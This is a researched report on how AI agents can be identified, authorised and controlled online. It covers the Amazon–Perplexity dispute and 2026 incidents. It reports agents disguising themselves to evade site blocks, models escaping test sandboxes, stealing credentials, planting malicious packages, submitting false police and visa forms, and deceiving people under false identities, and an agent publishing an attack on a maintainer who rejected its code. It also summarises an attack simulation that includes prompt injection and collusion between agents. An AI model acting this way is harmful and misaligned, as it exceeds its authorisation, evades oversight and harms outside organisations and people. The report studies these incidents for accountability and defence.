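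The decision is narrow. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) points out that the judges were assessing Amazon's chances on the evidence so far, not deciding the case. They left open whether Perplexity is liable under other laws. Their reasoning also depends on where each part of the system runs. ChatGPT's cloud browser, for example, contacts websites from a remote computer instead of the user's own, so a court might well decide a case about it differently.

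Wilson Sonsini advises companies that offer agents to avoid connecting their own computers directly to the websites their agents visit. If companies follow that advice, more agents will run inside users' browsers, where they are hardest for websites to recognise.

### Amazon turns to contract law

The appeal judges noted that Amazon could still regulate its customers' access through its terms of service. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint based on contract law on 21 September. Amazon also accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that evidence from its own servers contradicted. If that statement was about which computers contacted Amazon, the dispute could undermine the August ruling. The trial court appears not to have ruled on the new complaint by early December.

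The evening before it filed, Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the assistant. Customers who sent Muse to the store saw a notice that an "unauthorized AI agent" was breaking terms they had agreed to. Amazon complains that Muse does not identify itself while browsing. A label would make Muse easier to recognise, but Amazon could evidently recognise and block at least some of its visits without one. The Muse block may not last, since Amazon's first block on Comet held for less than a day.

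### Cloudflare's test of Perplexity

In the same month that Amazon found Comet in its store, Cloudflare accused Perplexity of disguising itself on public websites. Cloudflare's *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives* (2025) followed complaints from site owners that Perplexity was still getting their pages after they had disallowed its two declared programs in robots.txt and blocked them by name.

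Cloudflare set up several new websites that no search engine had indexed, and used robots.txt to tell all bots to keep out. It then asked Perplexity about the sites, and the answers included details from their pages. Because the sites were new and unlisted, Perplexity was unlikely to have found the details anywhere else. When Cloudflare ran the same test on ChatGPT, ChatGPT's bot read robots.txt and stopped crawling.

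Cloudflare found that when a site blocked Perplexity's declared programs, another program requested the page. It identified itself as Chrome on a Mac and used changing internet addresses outside the ranges Perplexity had published. Cloudflare estimated that this program made 3 to 6 million requests a day across tens of thousands of sites, compared with 20 to 25 million from the declared programs. On those figures, 11% to 23% of Perplexity's requests were disguised. Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots and began blocking the disguised program.

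Perplexity disputed Cloudflare's numbers, saying Cloudflare had wrongly attributed to it unrelated traffic from Browserbase, which Perplexity used only occasionally. It also denied that its agents were crawlers. A crawler collects pages in advance, whereas user-driven agents "only act when users make specific requests", according to the reply quoted in The Verge Today's *Perplexity stealth crawling cloudflare ai bots report*.

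If Perplexity is right about Browserbase, the daily totals are too high, but that error would not explain Perplexity's answers about the test sites. The distinction between fetching and crawling fits the test, because Cloudflare's staff asked their questions as users. A site owner who objects to bulk copying might not mind a single visit on behalf of one reader. But these owners had refused both Perplexity's crawler and its user-driven program by name. The distinction is a reason to let the program in, but it doesn't justify returning after a refusal and identifying itself as Chrome.

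Cloudflare has a commercial interest in the dispute because its service that charges AI companies for access works only if it can recognise their programs.

Perplexity's argument that the user is the real visitor is also weaker here than in the Amazon case. Comet sends its requests from the user's computer, but in Cloudflare's test the requests came from other machines, and the person asking the question never contacted the website.

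### Whether a user's agent should have to identify itself

Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps and online travel agencies, which deal openly with restaurants and airlines and respect a business's decision not to take part. On this view, a shop may choose whom it does business with, and an agent disguised as a customer takes that choice away. Security is another reason for agents to identify themselves. If a malicious page has tricked an agent into a bad purchase, the shop might prevent it by asking the customer to confirm the order, but only if the shop knows that an agent is placing it.

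Perplexity bases its argument on the user's rights. In a blog post quoted by TipRanks, it said software used to be a tool like a wrench but is now "also becoming labor: an assistant, an employee, an agent". People can normally send a human assistant to a shop without the shop's approval, and Perplexity wants them to be equally free to send software.

Perplexity also says Amazon's real motive is to protect its business. In its appeal, it argued that Amazon wanted to promote its own AI tools and "bombard" shoppers with advertisements (Atkins, 2026, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*). An agent that goes straight to the cheapest filter ignores the advertisements. Amazon has complained that agents also bypass the personalised parts of its pages. It presents this as a loss to customers, but it may be a loss to Amazon too. If every agent had to carry a label, a dominant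 shop could admit its own agents and block all the others.

Critics of Web Bot Auth fear that signed identities will shut out researchers, and compulsory labels could do the same. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation, told the appeals court that journalists and researchers study online platforms with automated tools, often through accounts that volunteers share with them.

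Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, sees merit on both sides in comments published with McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*. Goldman asks why the law should not support a refusal as clear as Amazon's, and accepts that websites need the power to refuse access to defend against hostile attacks. But Goldman expects websites to claim more power than they need. If websites rely on their terms of service, ordinary people could face serious legal claims for not checking whether each site allowed their software.

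Much of the conflict arises because Amazon wants agents to identify themselves and also wants an unlimited right to refuse those that do. A law could require agents to identify themselves while allowing dominant shops to refuse them only for specific reasons, such as a security flaw or an excessive number of requests. Perplexity would then have little excuse for identifying its agent as Chrome. Judging the reasons would be hard, since Amazon's letter mixes reports of security flaws with complaints that customers don't see its recommendations.

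### What a court order could reach

Every copy of the Assistant depends on instructions from Perplexity's servers. If the March injunction had taken effect, Perplexity could have obeyed it by stopping those servers from sending instructions for Amazon's pages. Every copy would have stopped working on those pages at once, without Amazon having to recognise any of them. A signature can't stop the copies this way, because it only lets a website identify which requests to refuse. Perplexity would probably have complied, because it is an identified company with a business to protect.

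Amazon waited 125 days from its complaint to the injunction, and the appeals court suspended the order within another eight days. Perplexity had gotten past Amazon's technical block in less than a day. The wait for an injunction was tolerable for an agent that buys household goods, but would not be for one that was emptying bank accounts. Judges can issue emergency orders much faster, though the victim still has to know whom to sue.

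The August ruling also treated each user as the visitor under the anti-hacking law, and so as the party legally responsible for the agent's visits, even though Perplexity can still stop every copy of the agent. This made Amazon's problem less like a dispute with one identified company and more like one involving many separate operators. Amazon could enforce its terms against those users one by one, but they are also its customers.

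Even if Amazon won completely, the ruling's effect would depend on the agent needing Perplexity's servers. If a similar agent ran entirely on users' own computers, a court could order its author to stop distributing it, but the order would not disable copies already installed.

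## Agent IDs tested on the incidents of 2026

Amazon knew whose agent was in its store, but a police force and at least two companies did not know that an AI company's agent had used their website or entered their computers until the AI company told them in 2026, sometimes months later. They might have found out sooner from an agent ID, a record that an agent presents to the services it uses and that leads to a person or company responsible for the agent.

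### What an ID contains

The IDs in *IDs for AI Systems* name the deploying company and any parent agent. *AICID* (2026) gives a fuller example, for AI systems that contribute to scientific papers. Each record in its early version should contain at least:

- the ID itself, a permanent string of letters and digits
- the agent's name and type
- the underlying AI model and its version
- the human operator
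- the papers, datasets and software the agent has worked on

A journal would ask for the ID when it received a manuscript and look it up in a public registry.

Someone harmed by an agent mainly needs the operator's name. The model version could help too. If several websites report the same trouble from one version, its developer should probably look for a fault in the model, not in one customer's instructions.

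Naming the operator publicly suits scientific papers, whose human authors normally sign their work, but is much less suitable for an agent that books medical appointments. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) leaves open when an ID should lead to information about the user, and whether a website that has an agent's ID should be allowed to contact the agent. It also warns that attackers could use IDs to pick out particular agents and their users.

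*IDs for AI Systems* recommends only limited experiments. It considers the case for IDs strongest where agents move money or contact real people. A payment service might limit how often an agent without an ID could use it, but should still allow the agent access. That is milder than the outright refusal the paper considers for telephone scams, and a patient scammer would still be able to operate within the limit.

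### How one agent passes authority to another

An ID shows who is responsible for an agent, but not what the agent may do. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes that websites be able to verify that a visitor is an AI agent, that it acts for a specific person, and that this person has permitted the action. The paper compares this to letting a calendar application read your calendar. It proposes the same checks for agents on the user's own computer and agents on a company's servers.

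The permission has to survive when one agent starts another. Suppose the heating company's purchasing agent starts a second agent to order furnace filters. A chain of signed permissions could work like this:

1. A manager signs a permission for the purchasing agent to spend up to $500 on parts until Friday.
2. The purchasing agent signs a narrower one for the second agent, which may spend up to $100 at one supplier today.
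3. The second agent signs its order and sends it to the supplier with both permissions.
4. The supplier checks all the signatures and expiry dates. It confirms that the second permission does not exceed the first, and that the order fits within both.

If the second agent tries to spend $800, the supplier refuses the order, whatever the agent's reason for placing it. If an order causes a dispute, the supplier can follow the signatures back to the manager. But a chain like this restrains an agent only at websites that require it.

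### Who issues and revokes IDs

The supplier also needs a reason to believe that the manager's key belongs to the heating company. Nguyen and Husain (2026) propose in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* that each organisation run its own certification authority and issue certificates to its own agents. Two organisations that want to work together first exchange their authorities' public keys. Each keeps its own list of the IDs it no longer accepts.

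No body oversees these authorities as the Governance Authority does in the telephone system, so each partner has to find out about a bad organisation and revoke it separately. The design also assumes that the partners know each other, but a police force cannot exchange keys with every company whose agent might open its website.

The US government's main work on agent identity has a similar limit. In February 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft concept paper by Booth, Fisher and colleagues. Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security* says NIST wants to demonstrate identity and permission checks for agents in enterprise settings, using products already on the market, and then write a practical guide. Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and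 authorization controls for AI agents* describes the agents as ones that can access enterprise systems.

The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). Galluzzo, one of the paper's four authors, was scheduled to present NIST's next steps on 10 November, but the guide does not appear to be out by early December. The guide could help a company control the agents on its own systems, but a website that receives a stranger's agent would need something else.

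### A simulation of 14 attacks

Nguyen and Husain also tested their design by simulating eight organisations, each with the same five AI agents. Four handled admissions, financial aid, student records and advising, and the fifth dealt with other organisations. The attacks involved two of the eight organisations. In one attack, an agent at the first organisation told the second to change its own records to show that a student had graduated.

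Nguyen and Husain started with no defences and added four checks one at a time:

- Identity: the agent must sign its request with its own key.
- Certificate: a recognised organisation's authority must have issued the agent a certificate that is still valid.
- Set-up: the agent's model, tools and standing instructions must match approved versions.
- Permissions: fixed rules apply each time an agent reads or changes a database.

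They ran most attacks 75 times at each stage, three times for each combination of five wordings and five AI models. Five AI judges then voted on whether each attack had been stopped. The table gives the share of attempts stopped for seven of the attacks.

| Attack | No defences | Identity | Identity and certificate | All four checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider without credentials | 20% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
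| Different model swapped in | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Unauthorised change to another organisation's records | 15% | 19% | 13% | 71% |
| Compromised agent | 44% | 61% | 68% | 67% |
| Malicious insider | 96% | 87% | 84% | 81% |
| Collusion between agents | 31% | 21% | 23% | 32% |
| Instructions hidden in data the agent reads | 51% | 53% | 52% | 52% |

The perfect score against outsiders was almost guaranteed, because the software rejects any request without a key before an agent reads it. Without that rule, an attack failed only when the model refused the request. A public website could not use this rule, because its human visitors don't have keys either.

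Nothing in the design explains the changes between columns for attackers with valid credentials (compromised agents, insiders and colluding agents), so Nguyen and Husain treat those changes as noise. The changes therefore aren't evidence that the checks did harm in the insider case, where the numbers were lower, or helped in the compromised-agent case, where they were higher. Colluding agents combine private data from two offices, which looks exactly like legitimate work that involves both. The system allows the request and flags it for review in a signed log.

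The swapped model also had valid credentials, because the agent kept its key and certificate when the model behind it changed. Only the set-up check detected the swap. In the version released for general use, the computer that runs the agent reports its own set-up, so a dishonest operator could send a false report.

Across all 14 attacks, the identity check alone raised the share stopped from 43% to 49%, and the four checks together raised it to 84%. Legitimate tasks succeeded about as often as before. These totals are rough because Nguyen and Husain filled in some of the results for three attacks by reasoning instead of running tests, and may have scored some early trials on empty replies from the models. Four of the five judges were also among the models tested.

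The models were also small or old, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku. A current model would probably refuse some of these requests more often and carry out others more skilfully. That matters little for the outsider, who has no key whichever model is running, but the results in the lower half of the table could change a great deal.

### The murder tip and the visa applications

On 18 July 2026 Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page was on a Philadelphia police site that collects tips about unsolved murders. According to Associated Press' *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Claude filled in the site's form, saying it might have information about a case. The police learned of this only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. They then found the tip in the site's records,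 where it had been marked as spam and had gone no further.

Another Anthropic test model submitted 20 visa applications through the form on the State Department's public website, one in May and 19 in August. A department official said none had been processed (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*). Anthropic reported the applications to the department on 8 October.

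The next day Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had submitted sensitive forms, run commands on a server, reached restricted data and got around limits on its own browsing tool. Some of the sites belonged to federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic described the real-world impact as minimal and said it had notified every agency involved.

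An ID is most likely to work in cases like the murder tip. Anthropic had sent the agent to real websites on purpose, so it could have given the agent an ID or signed its requests. Anthropic is also an identified company with reason to want to hear about mistakes. The police site could have refused any submission that arrived with an agent's ID, without asking human visitors for identification, which could frighten off witnesses.

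The site could also have accepted the form and automatically sent a receipt to the contact listed in the ID. Anthropic might then have learned of the tip on 18 July, if someone had read the receipt. Sending a receipt is one possible answer to the question in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* about what a website should be able to do with an agent's ID.

An ID would have done less to protect the murder investigation, because the tip never reached the police. The tip was marked as spam, and whatever the reason, this did not require anyone to know that an AI agent had sent it.

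### Months before anyone was told

Anthropic had already disclosed more serious incidents. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the company's models had entered the systems of three outside organisations during security tests. The models were supposed to break into simulated computers, but the test machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that supplied the test environment.

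In the worst incident, the model took login credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. In another, it published a harmful software package to a public registry, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth incident that the first search had missed.

| What Claude did | When | When Anthropic found out | When it told those affected |
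|---|---|---|---|
| Entered outside systems (the fourth incident) | January 2026 | August | By 9 September |
| Entered the systems of three organisations | Earliest in April | 24 July | 27 July, except one it could not yet reach |
| Submitted visa applications | May and August | Late September | 8 October |
| Submitted the murder tip | 18 July | Probably late September | 7 October |

Most of each delay came before Anthropic knew what had happened. It took at least 12 weeks to discover the earliest of the intrusions in the July disclosure, then three days to start notifying the organisations. The company had records of what its agents did but had not searched them for this kind of problem until OpenAI disclosed a similar incident on 21 July.

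An ID that pointed to a single run of an agent could have made Anthropic's search much shorter. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. If one of the affected companies had sent Anthropic a run's ID from its server logs, staff could have opened the right transcript directly. With an ID that named only Anthropic, the victim would have known whom to contact, but Anthropic would still have had to search the same transcripts.

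All of this depends on the victim noticing the activity. The two organisations that Anthropic reached in July had not detected it, so they would have had no reason to look up an ID.

### Agents that were not supposed to be online

The intruding agents probably would not have carried IDs. Anthropic believed the test machines had no internet connection, so it had no reason to give the agents IDs for outside websites.

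The incident at OpenAI is a harder case. OpenAI's technical report says that in July its models got past controls meant to keep them off the internet during internal security tests. They broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also read 956 stored secrets on OpenAI's own systems. ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026) reports that OpenAI later found more affected organisations than it had first announced.

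If a company attaches IDs at the gateway its agents normally use to reach the web, an agent that gets out another way would carry no ID. If the company instead builds the ID into each agent's software, an agent that controls the machine it runs on may be able to leave the ID off. In either case, Hugging Face would have seen an unidentified intruder.

Stolen credentials are also a problem because they make an intruder look like a legitimate user. OpenAI's agents obtained credentials for Hugging Face's live systems, and Claude used a security company's credentials to go further into that company's systems. An agent with stolen credentials resembles the compromised agent in the simulation, which the identity checks did not clearly help to stop.

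In the one case where an outside service acted by itself, the software registry's automated security removed Claude's package after about an hour, but the 15 systems had already run it. The registry removed the package without knowing who had published it. Claude had opened its account with a newly created email address, so the registry could not have traced it to Anthropic from the account details alone. Even if the registry had required an agent ID for automated uploads, Claude could have signed up as a person.

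Hugging Face had someone to contact once OpenAI had identified its own models as the source of the breach. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI's help with the investigation and repairs. A hidden operator would not have come forward to offer that help.

### Two names for one agent

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a security exercise. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Liu and Gold report in *AI agents fake identities, target real people in new security incident* that the model used false identities to deceive people and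 tried to plant malicious code.

An ID would have had to name the institute as the operator, because it was running the agent and could stop the test. Anthropic had made the model, so someone who learned only that the sender was Claude would probably have written to Anthropic, which would have had to find out who was using the model. The *AICID* record avoids this confusion by listing the model and the operator separately.

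The people Claude deceived might not have seen an ID. A website's software can check an ID that arrives with a request, but a person who receives a message under a false name would see one only if the email or messaging service passed it on and displayed it. A visible label saying that the sender was an AI agent under test would probably have prevented the deception, which is a good argument for showing IDs to people as well as to websites.

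### What an ID cannot decide

None of these IDs would have changed what the agents tried to do. In the July incidents, Anthropic's three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised this in all four of its runs and carried on. Mythos 5 considered the possibility early, then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation. An unreleased research model stopped after concluding that it had entered a real company's system. Anthropic warns that the three cases were not a controlled comparison, but in each of them the outcome depended on what the model believed and how it responded.

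Anthropic says most of the actions it reported in October were a form of "persistence", in which Claude looks for a way around an obstacle instead of giving up. The company is changing the models' training to make this less common. People may behave better when they have to give their names, because they can be punished or embarrassed, but nobody appears to have shown that AI agents behave better when they carry an ID.

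Limits on an agent's permissions can stop a harmful action even if the agent keeps trying to take it. In the simulation, the rule against changing another organisation's records did much more than the identity check to prevent unauthorised changes. Anthropic could have applied a similar rule in Philadelphia by letting the agent read web pages but not submit forms, and the police would not have needed to install anything.

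The AI companies have mostly chosen remedies of this kind. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes software that looks for agents trying to break out of a test or unexpectedly getting internet access. The software blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. It might have prevented the intrusions, but perhaps not the murder tip, since that agent was supposed to be using the web. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic went further in October and cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. That protects outside websites for now, but makes it harder to learn how an agent behaves on them before customers use it.

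### The White House's reporting rule

On 9 October 2026, a White House group called the Super Intelligence Force said AI companies must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and repair any harm. It called this "not optional", but Curi and colleagues note that it did not explain how it would enforce the requirement or penalise companies that ignored it. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, describes the order as a rare attempt by the Trump administration to exert more power over AI developers.

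Immediate disclosure would have shortened the later part of Anthropic's delays. The company discovered the October incidents in late September, so the police and the State Department could have heard about them one or two weeks earlier. The rule would not have helped in the preceding months, when Anthropic did not know about them.

In telephone traceback, a company must answer questions about a call even if it had noticed no problem. A similar duty for AI companies would let a website send in the ID of a troublesome agent and require the company to look up that run within a day. The website would need the ID to know which company to ask, and without the duty to answer, the company could leave the question in a support queue.

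## Agents run by hidden or distributed operators

A duty to look up an agent's run is useful only if the agent's ID leads to a company with records of that run. Some agents run on a home computer or a rented server and use an open-weight model, which anyone can download, so there may be no AI company to ask. Investigators may find nobody responsible, or thousands of unconnected people. The remaining option is to refuse the agent something it needs, such as a server or a way to collect money. Since at least 2008, security researchers have measured how well this works, mostly against spam and attacks on websites.

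### How many people run their own agents

OpenClaw, created by the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger, is a free agent program that people install themselves. The user connects it to an AI model and gives it access to services such as email and a calendar. The licence lets anyone copy and change the code, so Steinberger cannot recall the copies already in use.

OpenClaw's first code appeared on 25 November 2025. Less than three months later, the project had 196,000 stars on GitHub, a code-sharing site where users star projects they like (Willison, 2026). It had 372,800 by 19 May, according to Star History's *openclaw/openclaw* (2026). Stars measure interest rather than use. Censys comes closer to measuring use by scanning the internet for OpenClaw's control page. Its *OpenClaw in the Wild* reports about 1,000 copies in late January 2026 and 21,639 less than a week later.

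Later counts differ. CyberDesserts' *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026) cites 135,000 copies found by the security firm SecurityScorecard in February, and uses Censys data to count 63,070 on 31 March. *ASTELD* (2026), a paper on classifying agents, repeats a figure of more than 500,000 for late March, about eight times the Censys count. Such scans miss copies installed as the instructions recommend, which accept connections only from their own machine. The total is probably well above the Censys count, but nobody knows by how much.

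Most of the visible copies of OpenClaw run on a few companies' servers. *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* (2026) checked 2,500 of their internet addresses and found 98.6% on commercial hosting, with DigitalOcean, Alibaba and Tencent together hosting 74%. In the March data, about half were on three Chinese clouds. These companies could shut down a large share of the visible copies. But the scans would miss most copies on laptops behind home routers, so OpenClaw depends less on cloud companies than these figures suggest.

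### The agent that attacked a software maintainer

In February 2026 an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a code change to matplotlib, a popular software library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it. Shambaugh's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* explains that matplotlib requires a human to be involved in new contributions and the maintainers had set this task aside for beginners. The agent responded with a blog post of about 1,100 words that accused Shambaugh of prejudice. About a quarter of the online comments Shambaugh saw sided with the agent.

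Nobody knew who ran the agent. Its public activity showed that it had worked day and night for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours into that stretch. Shambaugh considered this good evidence that it was acting by itself. Shambaugh asked the operator to come forward, anonymously if necessary, and six days after the attack someone did so without giving a name.

The operator called the project a social experiment and denied ordering the post or reading it in advance. The agent ran on a separate virtual machine with its own accounts. The operator switched between models from several providers, so no single company could see everything the agent did. None of this can be verified. Shambaugh put the odds at 75% that the agent wrote the post without direction, 20% that the operator directed or approved it, and 5% that a human had only pretended to be an agent.

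Shambaugh learned how the agent had probably worked, but not whom to hold responsible. A court might have got further, because GitHub, the model providers and any company that rented out the machine would have had account records. Those records could have identified the operator unless the details in them were false.

Blocking would have been simpler. The agent submitted its code and published its blog through the same GitHub account, so GitHub could have stopped both by suspending it. Shambaugh asked GitHub not to delete the account, so that the public record would survive, and asked the operator to shut the agent down. The account then became inactive.

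Shambaugh says ChatGPT and Claude would refuse to write such an attack if asked through their own websites. If the operator's account is true, commercial models wrote this one anyway. Open-weight models on personal computers are a harder problem, because no provider can see what they write.

### Residential proxies and the households behind them

A hidden operator also has to disguise where the agent's traffic comes from, often with a residential proxy service, which routes the traffic through home devices. Lumen's *Symbiotic parasites the modern proxy ecosystem* describes how these services get access to the devices. Some pay people to share their connections. Others pay app developers to include proxy code, or use devices such as cheap TV boxes that come with the code installed. Many owners don't know that their device is relaying strangers' traffic.

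When an agent uses the service, its request goes to the proxy company, then to one of these devices, and then to the website. The request reaches the website from an ordinary household's IP address. The next request can come from a different household in another city.

Residential proxy networks are very large. The tracking firm Spur told Krebs on Security (2025) that it had seen 250 million residential proxy addresses in 90 days. The number of devices is smaller, since internet providers regularly give homes new addresses. Lumen, a network company, sees nearly 20 million addresses a day on the networks it considers malicious.

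A website that blocks one of these addresses blocks the household too. Some internet providers also put many customers behind a single address, so blocking one infected TV box can block the neighbours as well. In an example from Lumen, a café's connection becomes part of the proxy network when a customer whose phone contains proxy code joins the Wi-Fi.

Lists of proxy addresses also go out of date quickly. Layer3 Intel's *Measuring the NetNut takedown* tracked the addresses of NetNut, a large proxy network, after it shut down in July 2026. Within two weeks, 79% of the addresses seen in its last two days had appeared on another proxy network, compared with 35% of those last seen 14 to 30 days before the shutdown. A website using a month-old list would therefore mostly block addresses that no longer seemed to carry proxy traffic.

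Google Search apparently responds more mildly. According to Layer3, it shows CAPTCHAs to visitors from known proxy addresses if their browsers have no cookies or history. Most people in an affected home would notice nothing, but someone who opened a private window would have to solve a CAPTCHA.

### Google's action against IPIDEA

Shutting down the proxy network avoids blocking households. On 28 January 2026, Google announced that it had acted against IPIDEA, one of the largest such networks. *Google's Cyber Disruption Unit Kicks Its First Goal* (Uren, 2026) reports that Google had obtained court orders to take down the domains IPIDEA used to control devices and sell its service. Cloudflare helped disrupt the lookups that connect those domains to servers. SecurityWeek's *Google Disrupts IPIDEA Proxy Network* reports that Google also set Android's built-in security software to remove apps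 that contained IPIDEA's code. Google had found more than 600 Android apps connected to the network. *Google disrupts large residential proxy network* (Babu, 2026) adds that at least 13 proxy brands went offline.

Google said it had reduced the pool of available devices "by millions". Lumen's first count supports this: Particle.news' *Google-Led Operation Cuts IPIDEA Proxy Network by About 40%* reports a drop from about 8.5 million proxies a day before the action to 5 million afterwards. The Wall Street Journal, cited by Uren, put the figure much higher, at more than nine million Android devices. That is more than Lumen saw in a day, so it may include devices that were rarely online.

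Lumen found that IPIDEA was working again within hours of Google's action, and CyberScoop's *Despite multiple takedowns, botnets continue to grow* says it was soon back at nearly half strength. For months it had about a quarter fewer devices than before and carried a third less traffic. It then moved its devices to new servers, and by early July it was larger than before the action, with close to 10 million addresses a day.

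Some of IPIDEA's competitors shrank too. NetNut's network lost about 15% of its devices and never fully recovered. Jaguar's lost many from February to May, while Kookeey's lost none. A month after Google's action, the operators of G3Proxy moved most of their control servers from the US to China, probably to protect them from a similar takedown.

### Where NetNut's devices went

Google, the FBI, Lumen and others acted against NetNut on 2 July 2026. In the announcement, *Google's Continued Disruption of Malicious Residential Proxy Networks* (2026), Google Threat Intelligence Group acknowledged that IPIDEA had seemed resilient and explained that proxy companies buy capacity from competitors when they lose their own devices.

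Layer3 counted about 1.2 million NetNut addresses an hour before the action and 99.9% fewer by 5 July, but most of the addresses remained available on other networks. Layer3 found that in an ordinary period in June, 86% of NetNut's freshest addresses also appeared on other networks within two weeks. After the shutdown, the share was 79%. Layer3 estimated that the action removed about 1.06 million addresses from the market beyond normal turnover, or 3% of the 33 million that NetNut had used in its last month.

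An address that reappears may belong to a second infected device in the same home, so the 3% is only a rough guide to the number of devices removed. Layer3 also argues that Google chose its targets to protect its search results from copying. Its evidence for this is only circumstantial, but the measurements do not depend on that claim.

Residential proxy networks share much of their supply. IPinfo's *Inside the Residential Proxy Underground* found 46% of residential proxy addresses in more than one company's network. After Dutch police took down the devices behind a service called ASOCKS, the devices stayed offline, but the service continued with almost no interruption by selling access to other networks. Lumen concludes that police and companies need to act against several sellers and their suppliers at once.

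### What earlier takedowns achieved

In November 2008 two internet carriers disconnected McColo, a hosting company in California, after the journalist Brian Krebs gave them evidence about its customers. McColo hosted the servers that controlled several of the largest spam botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers. Without those servers, the computers stopped receiving instructions. Google's email-filtering service, Postini, measured a fall in spam of about 70%. Spam returned to its old level about four months later, in the second half of March 2009.

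Researchers then looked for a part of the spam business that would be harder to replace. In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011) followed links from three months of spam, almost a billion web addresses. They identified the companies that registered and hosted the advertised shops and placed 120 test orders to learn which banks took the money. Three banks handled payments for about 95% of the spam-advertised medicines, counterfeit luxury goods and software in the study. Replacing a bank took shops more time and money than replacing a domain name, which was cheap.

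*Click Trajectories* found a weak point but did not test what would happen if someone used it. A follow-up by McCoy and colleagues (2012), *Priceless*, tracked such payments over two years while brand owners complained to the card networks. Banks closed sellers' accounts. Many sellers had to look for new banks, and some struggled to take card payments at all.

The best measurements of how police action affects attacks come from studying booters, websites that sell attacks to knock other sites or gamers offline. *Booting the Booters* (Collier and colleagues, 2019) used a statistical model and five years of attack records to compare attacks after each police action with the usual trend. Taking down one booter had only a brief effect. An FBI operation in December 2018, which combined arrests with the seizure of 15 sites, reduced attacks by about a third for at least 10 weeks.

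Vu and colleagues (2025) studied a larger operation in *Assessing the Aftermath*. The operation's first wave, in December 2022, reduced attacks by 20% to 40% for at most about six weeks. More than half of the seized sites returned, typically within a day. A second wave in 2023 had little effect on the number of attacks. However, the sites that returned under new addresses lost 80% to 90% of their visitors.

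| Action | Measured fall | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| McColo disconnected, 2008 | Spam down about 70% | About 4 months |
| FBI booter operation, 2018 | Attacks down about a third | At least 10 weeks |
| First wave of booter seizures, 2022 | Attacks down 20–40% | At most about 6 weeks |
| IPIDEA, January 2026 | Devices down about 25%, after a larger initial fall | About 5 months |
| NetNut, July 2026 | About 3% of its addresses left the market | Measured for 2 weeks |

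These studies measured different things, so the percentages don't show which method works best. None of the measured reductions was permanent.

### What an agent still needs

An AI agent depends on more services than a spam botnet does, because it also needs a model. Each service is a possible chokepoint.

| Need | How concentrated supply is | Who can refuse | Substitutes | Who else could be harmed |
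|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | A few companies for the strongest closed models, many hosts for open-weight ones | The model company or host | A downloaded model | Customers suspended by mistake |
| Computing | A few large clouds and many small hosts | The cloud company | A home computer or hijacked devices | Customers who cannot prove their identity |
| Telephone numbers | One administrator for US numbers, but many providers and resellers | Telephone companies | Foreign numbers, SIM farms | People who need an anonymous phone |
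| Accounts | A few large platforms | The platform | Stolen accounts, smaller platforms | New users and people who use pseudonyms |
| Domain names | One registry per ending, such as .com, but many sellers | The seller or registry | Another ending, or a page on a platform | Other users of a shared domain |
| Payment | A few card networks, many banks | The bank or card network | Cryptocurrency, stolen cards | Lawful businesses that banks consider risky |

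Model companies already close accounts that are misused. In August 2025 Anthropic reported banning a criminal who had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms. In November it described a Chinese state-sponsored group that had used Claude against about 30 targets. Anthropic spent ten days working out the scale of the operation, banning accounts as it found them, but the group had already broken into a few targets.

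Banned customers can come back under other names. In February 2026 Anthropic said three Chinese AI companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities. One network of resellers had run more than 20,000 accounts at once, mixing the requests used for copying with ordinary customers' requests. When Anthropic closed an account, another could take its place.

Switching model providers can be easier still. OpenAlternative's *ZeroClaw* describes a competitor to OpenClaw that connects to more than 70 of them. An operator can also download an open-weight model, and then no model provider can cut off access. But the largest open-weight models need far more memory than an ordinary home computer has. An operator who wants one may have to rent a server from a cloud company, which could then cut off access to the server.

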